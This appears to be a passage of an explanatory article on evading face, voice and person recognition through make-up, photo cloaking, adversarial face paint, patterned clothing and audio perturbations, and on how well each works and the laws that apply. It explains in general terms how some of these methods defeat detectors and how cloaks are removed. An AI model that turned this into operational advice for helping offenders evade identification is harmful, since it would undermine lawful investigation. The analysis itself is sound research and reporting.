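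Attackers would have reason to switch to a harder method if a defence stopped the simple one but not the harder one. The Shanghai attackers animated their photos because the face check expected a moving face, and they seem to have added nothing beyond what the check required. For voice, even the weakest spoof detector in Kassis and Hengartner's tests stopped most unaltered clones but let most altered ones through. A bank that installed such a detector would give fraudsters their first good reason to learn how to alter the sound.

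## Evasion by people who object to being identified

Some people try to defeat face and voice recognition because they object to software identifying them in the street or from pictures online, not because they want money or someone else's identity. Many publish their methods, and some sell clothes that use them.

### Make-up and altered photos

The artist Adam Harvey began CV Dazzle in 2010. It used asymmetric hairstyles and bold blocks of make-up, and took its name from the zigzag paint on First World War ships. Harvey Studio's *Stealth Wear* calls it camouflage from face detection, which happens before any templates are compared. The usual detector at the time compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. Suppose a person's cheeks average 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, their eyes average 0.4, and the detector requires a gap of at least 0.1. Dark paint that brings the cheeks down to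 0.45 narrows the gap to 0.05. The detector rejects any region that fails enough of these tests, so the matcher never receives it.

Neural networks have since replaced that kind of detector. Harvey now considers technical camouflage inherently a stopgap, according to Bluewin's *These clothes are meant to protect us from total surveillance*.

Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago, alters photos before their owner posts them. The alteration, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) called a cloak, moves a photo's template towards another person's but barely changes how the picture looks. If a company collects the cloaked photos and trains a recogniser on them, the recogniser associates the wrong templates with that user, so an ordinary picture taken later doesn't match. The researchers reported that this protected users at least 95% of the time, and at least 80% when the company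 also had some unaltered photos. LowKey, from 2021, works similarly.

Radiya-Dixit, Tramèr and colleagues accept in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that a cloak may work when its owner posts the photo. But the owner can't change a copy that a company has already taken, and the company can replace its recogniser at any time. They showed that a company could defeat cloaks by waiting for better models. The company could also run the public cloaking tool on photos it already had, then train a network to match the altered versions with the originals, or to detect cloaks.

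If a new model appears every year and each has a 30% chance of defeating the cloak, the photos have a 0.7⁵, or 17%, chance of still being protected after five years. The user can't protect these photos by improving the cloak later, since the company already has the old versions. This is less of a problem for something worn past a camera, because the wearer can change it next week, though not in footage the operator has kept.

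### Painted stripes on 20 faces

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked for a pattern that anyone could copy with face paint. They allowed only stripes and chevrons, and adjusted the shapes' width, angle and colours by computer to lower the similarity between painted and unpainted photos. They used photos of 1,680 people so that one pattern would work on every face. No stripe could be narrower than a sixteenth of the picture, because people can't reliably paint very fine ones.

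The researchers tested the best patterns on photos that GPT-5.2 had edited to add the paint, then on 20 volunteers. Painting a face took five to ten minutes, and the test on volunteers produced 1,120 photos from five angles and two distances. The table shows how accurately some of the ten models recognised pairs of photos as the same person. The last two columns are for the most effective pattern, a set of chevrons.

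| Model | Real faces, no paint | Real faces, random stripes | Generated pictures, chevrons | Real faces, chevrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 16.8% | 97.2% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
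| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The chevrons defeated about three in four comparisons in the generated pictures but one in five on real skin, where random stripes accounted for about a quarter of the effect. The simulation generally ranked the patterns correctly, but it placed IResNet18, the strongest model on real faces, among the five weakest. Borsukiewicz and colleagues write that it generally ranked both patterns and models correctly.

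The real test was also easy for the software because all of a volunteer's photos were taken on the same day in good lighting, so unpainted faces scored well above the threshold. Paint might be more effective when the software compares a face with an arrest photo taken ten years earlier. Several volunteers couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while painted, which the researchers attribute to a strict threshold. But Face ID uses infrared images, in which paint may look different, so this is weak evidence about ordinary cameras.

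### What a shirt has to fool

Clothing patterned to confuse computer vision is now easy to buy. Digital Trends' *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don't expect an invisibility cloak* lists T-shirts covered in fake faces from the German brand Urban Privacy, starting at €35, and knitted hoodies from the Italian label Cap_able for €620. Cap_able says that versions of YOLO, a common object detector, have classified its wearers as animals.

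That claim concerns a person detector, which draws a box around each body, not a face detector or matcher. Thys et al. (2019), in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, had shown that a printed patch could greatly lower a person detector's accuracy, including when a camera filmed the patch.

A shirt that hides the wearer's body from a person detector may not hide their identity, depending on how the operator has connected the detection and recognition programs. Suppose the shirt defeats the person detector 90% of the time, the face detector finds a bare face 99% of the time, and the matcher then recognises it 89% of the time. If the face detector searches the whole picture, the shirt makes no difference and the system identifies the wearer 0.99 × 0.89 = 88% of the time. If it searches only inside the boxes the person detector draws around bodies, the rate falls to about 9%. Someone buying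 a shirt can't know which arrangement the cameras on their street use.

Fake faces printed on clothing don't hide the wearer's own face. In the Darmstadt T-shirt test, detectors did pick up the printed faces, but software can score each face separately. The extra faces may waste computing time or cause errors in a system designed for one face per person.

Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, reports watching the artist Simon Weckert's shirt in action. A Gizmodo reporter repeated Weckert's result with a person detector running in a web browser, which boxed people far in the background but not the man in front. The Gizmodo test is good evidence that the shirt works on that kind of detector, but it did not include a deployed camera or a face matcher.

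Some products interfere with infrared sensors instead. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* cites a test of Zenni's coated glasses lenses by the news site 404 Media. The lenses stopped Face ID from unlocking an iPhone, but a face search still worked on an ordinary daylight photo of the wearer.

### Eleven algorithms and one camera

The most publicised project of 2026 is noRecognition, by Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a program that makes a pattern, tests it on detection software and adjusts it when it fails. Swearingen says he has run about 31 million tests and that his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried.

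Swearingen told Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that he had beaten each of the 11 models individually and was still searching for one pattern that works across many. The project acknowledges that no single pattern reliably beats all 11, according to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, though a buyer might assume that one shirt does.

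The 11 include five person detectors, four face detectors and only two face matchers, according to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand account on an amateur radio blog. Its detection figures come from simulations. Clothing that covered the whole body escaped a detector taken from a deployed camera in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7%. At that rate, a passer-by would escape ten independent frames in a row less than 1% of the time. As a sensible control, the project subtracts the effect of a plain black garment of the same size, since covering a body in anything hides some of it.

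Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* went further than the tests. It concluded that because the patterns beat the 11 algorithms, they could also fool Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI. But hiding a torso from a person detector would not defeat a Clearview face search. Swearingen's interview for the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* covered why person detection and face recognition are different problems.

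The project has tested its pattern on one type of deployed camera, a number plate reader made by Flock Safety. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes the test, which noRecognition ran with the YouTube channel Donut Media on a Toyota Yaris. The camera was more than 90% confident that the bare car was a vehicle. Swearingen says it saves a picture only when its confidence is 75% or above. The camera still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork. It failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

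The people promoting the pattern ran this test themselves, with one car and one camera, and it did not involve a face. Jennifer Bell, a fashion researcher in Nottingham, says that products of this kind have not been independently tested in the real world. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) shares her concern. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, he worries that the clothes are mostly "security theater" and adds that a software update could undo even a tested design. Buyers were still interested, and rawveg (2026), in *The Camouflage Hoodie*, reports that by 4 September 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 to a noRecognition campaign that had asked for $5,000.

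### Hiding a voice in a recording

Small changes to a recording can also hide the speaker from software, as the MEP method did. But a published recording has the same weakness as a cloaked photo, because the speaker can't alter other people's copies. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how fully someone else could remove the changes. They altered recordings either by computing a fresh change for each one or by using a trained network that produces the change in one pass. They then tried to restore the original with different amounts of knowledge:

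| What the remover knows | Fresh change for each recording | Change from a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the protection tool | Changes remain, with less effect on speaker recognition | Changes remain, with less effect on speaker recognition |
| The tool, so it can make its own examples | Changes hardly reduced | Changes largely removed |
| Everything, because tool and remover trained together | Not applicable | Changes almost entirely removed |

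The near-perfect result in the last row needs some explanation. The tool protects a recording x by adding a noise pattern n, weighted by a mask m that sets how much of it goes where:

x′ = x + ε × n × m

The remover then estimates −n and m, multiplies them and adds the result, which cancels the change. Chen and colleagues trained the two networks together to minimise

β × (protection loss) + (1 − β) × (removal loss)

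so the tool learned to make changes that its partner could undo. An eavesdropper would not normally have that help. The arrangement is more useful to a speaker who wants to publish a protected recording and let a trusted friend recover the original.

For a popular tool, the middle row is the most realistic, because anyone can download the tool, protect some recordings and train a remover on the original and protected versions. In that case, computing a fresh change for each recording looks much safer than using a trained network. But an investigator wants to identify the speaker rather than recover a clean recording, and the removers reduced the protection's effect on speaker recognition at all three levels of knowledge.

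### Self-defence, offenders and masks

The argument for evasion as self-defence starts with consent. According to The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, Rachele Didero, founder of Cap_able, points out that people can refuse cookies on a website but can't opt out of cameras in the street. Swearingen says he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras could track the participants.

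The strength of this argument depends on what happens to the pictures. British live systems immediately delete a face that matches nobody on the watchlist, so most passers-by gain little practical protection from a disguise. The Florida search system FACESNXT includes driving licence photos, so police could identify a protester with no criminal record from a picture of a crowd.

One objection is that the same pattern would help a wanted person. Borsukiewicz and colleagues reply that covering the face is simpler and hides it better, and that their paint is meant to make mass surveillance more expensive. This is a good answer where masks are legal and common, but a weaker one where they are banned or conspicuous, because an offender could still use an effective pattern that left the face visible. The researchers withheld their pictures of painted faces, as their ethics panel required. They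 also see military uses for the work, which the Luxembourg Army funded.

Laws on face coverings at protests deal with the same conflict. German federal law bans people at open-air demonstrations from disguising themselves to prevent identification. In 2019, France made it a crime to hide the face without good reason at a demonstration where disorder occurs or is likely. Hong Kong's ban of the same year expressly included paint. In areas of England and Wales where a senior officer has authorised it, police can require people to remove items worn mainly to conceal identity. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed a separate offence of concealing identity at protests, with defences for health, religion and work.

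Several American mask laws date from campaigns against the Ku Klux Klan. New York State repealed its law in 2020, but Nassau County on Long Island passed a new ban in 2024, with health and religious exemptions. Supporters say masks let violent people escape punishment. Opponents say fear of being identified keeps people away from lawful protests, a fear that face searches make more reasonable.

It is unclear how these laws apply to computed patterns, which may defeat software while leaving the person recognisable to an officer. Intent matters under the German wording, so stripes painted on to avoid cameras could be illegal. A patterned shirt leaves the face bare and seems to fall outside most of these rules. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, expects that clothing that really worked could be banned.

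The rules for cars are more specific. Centrum.cz reports that Czech law does not directly ban a patterned wrap but requires the front side windows to let through at least 70% of light. The covered windows that finally defeated the Flock camera would probably break that rule.

### Why a popular pattern becomes training data

When a detector misses someone in a patterned shirt, a person reviewing the footage can still see them, and software that was tracking them a moment earlier may still be able to estimate where they are. Either can label the picture "person", which gives the developer the example that the detector lacked. Instead of waiting for many wearers, the developer can also buy one shirt for €35, photograph it, and add the pattern to thousands of training pictures. *PBCAT* (Li et al., 2025) applies adversarial training to object detectors so that they resist printed patches and textures.

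Adversarial training tends to protect best against the kind of attack used in it, so retraining may not stop the next design. Swearingen therefore keeps his strongest patterns offline, and each garment in the limited edition has a unique pattern. This gives developers less to train on, but it also makes each wearer easier to single out. Carscoops remarks that the wrapped Yaris would be easy to pick out among a million others.

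Suppose someone in a one-off shirt passes 20 cameras, and each has a 10% chance of recognising their face. If the chances are independent, at least one camera will recognise them 88% of the time. In ordinary clothes, they would be identified at two places on average. In the one-off shirt, a single match lets an investigator search the rest of the footage for the pattern and identify them along the whole route.
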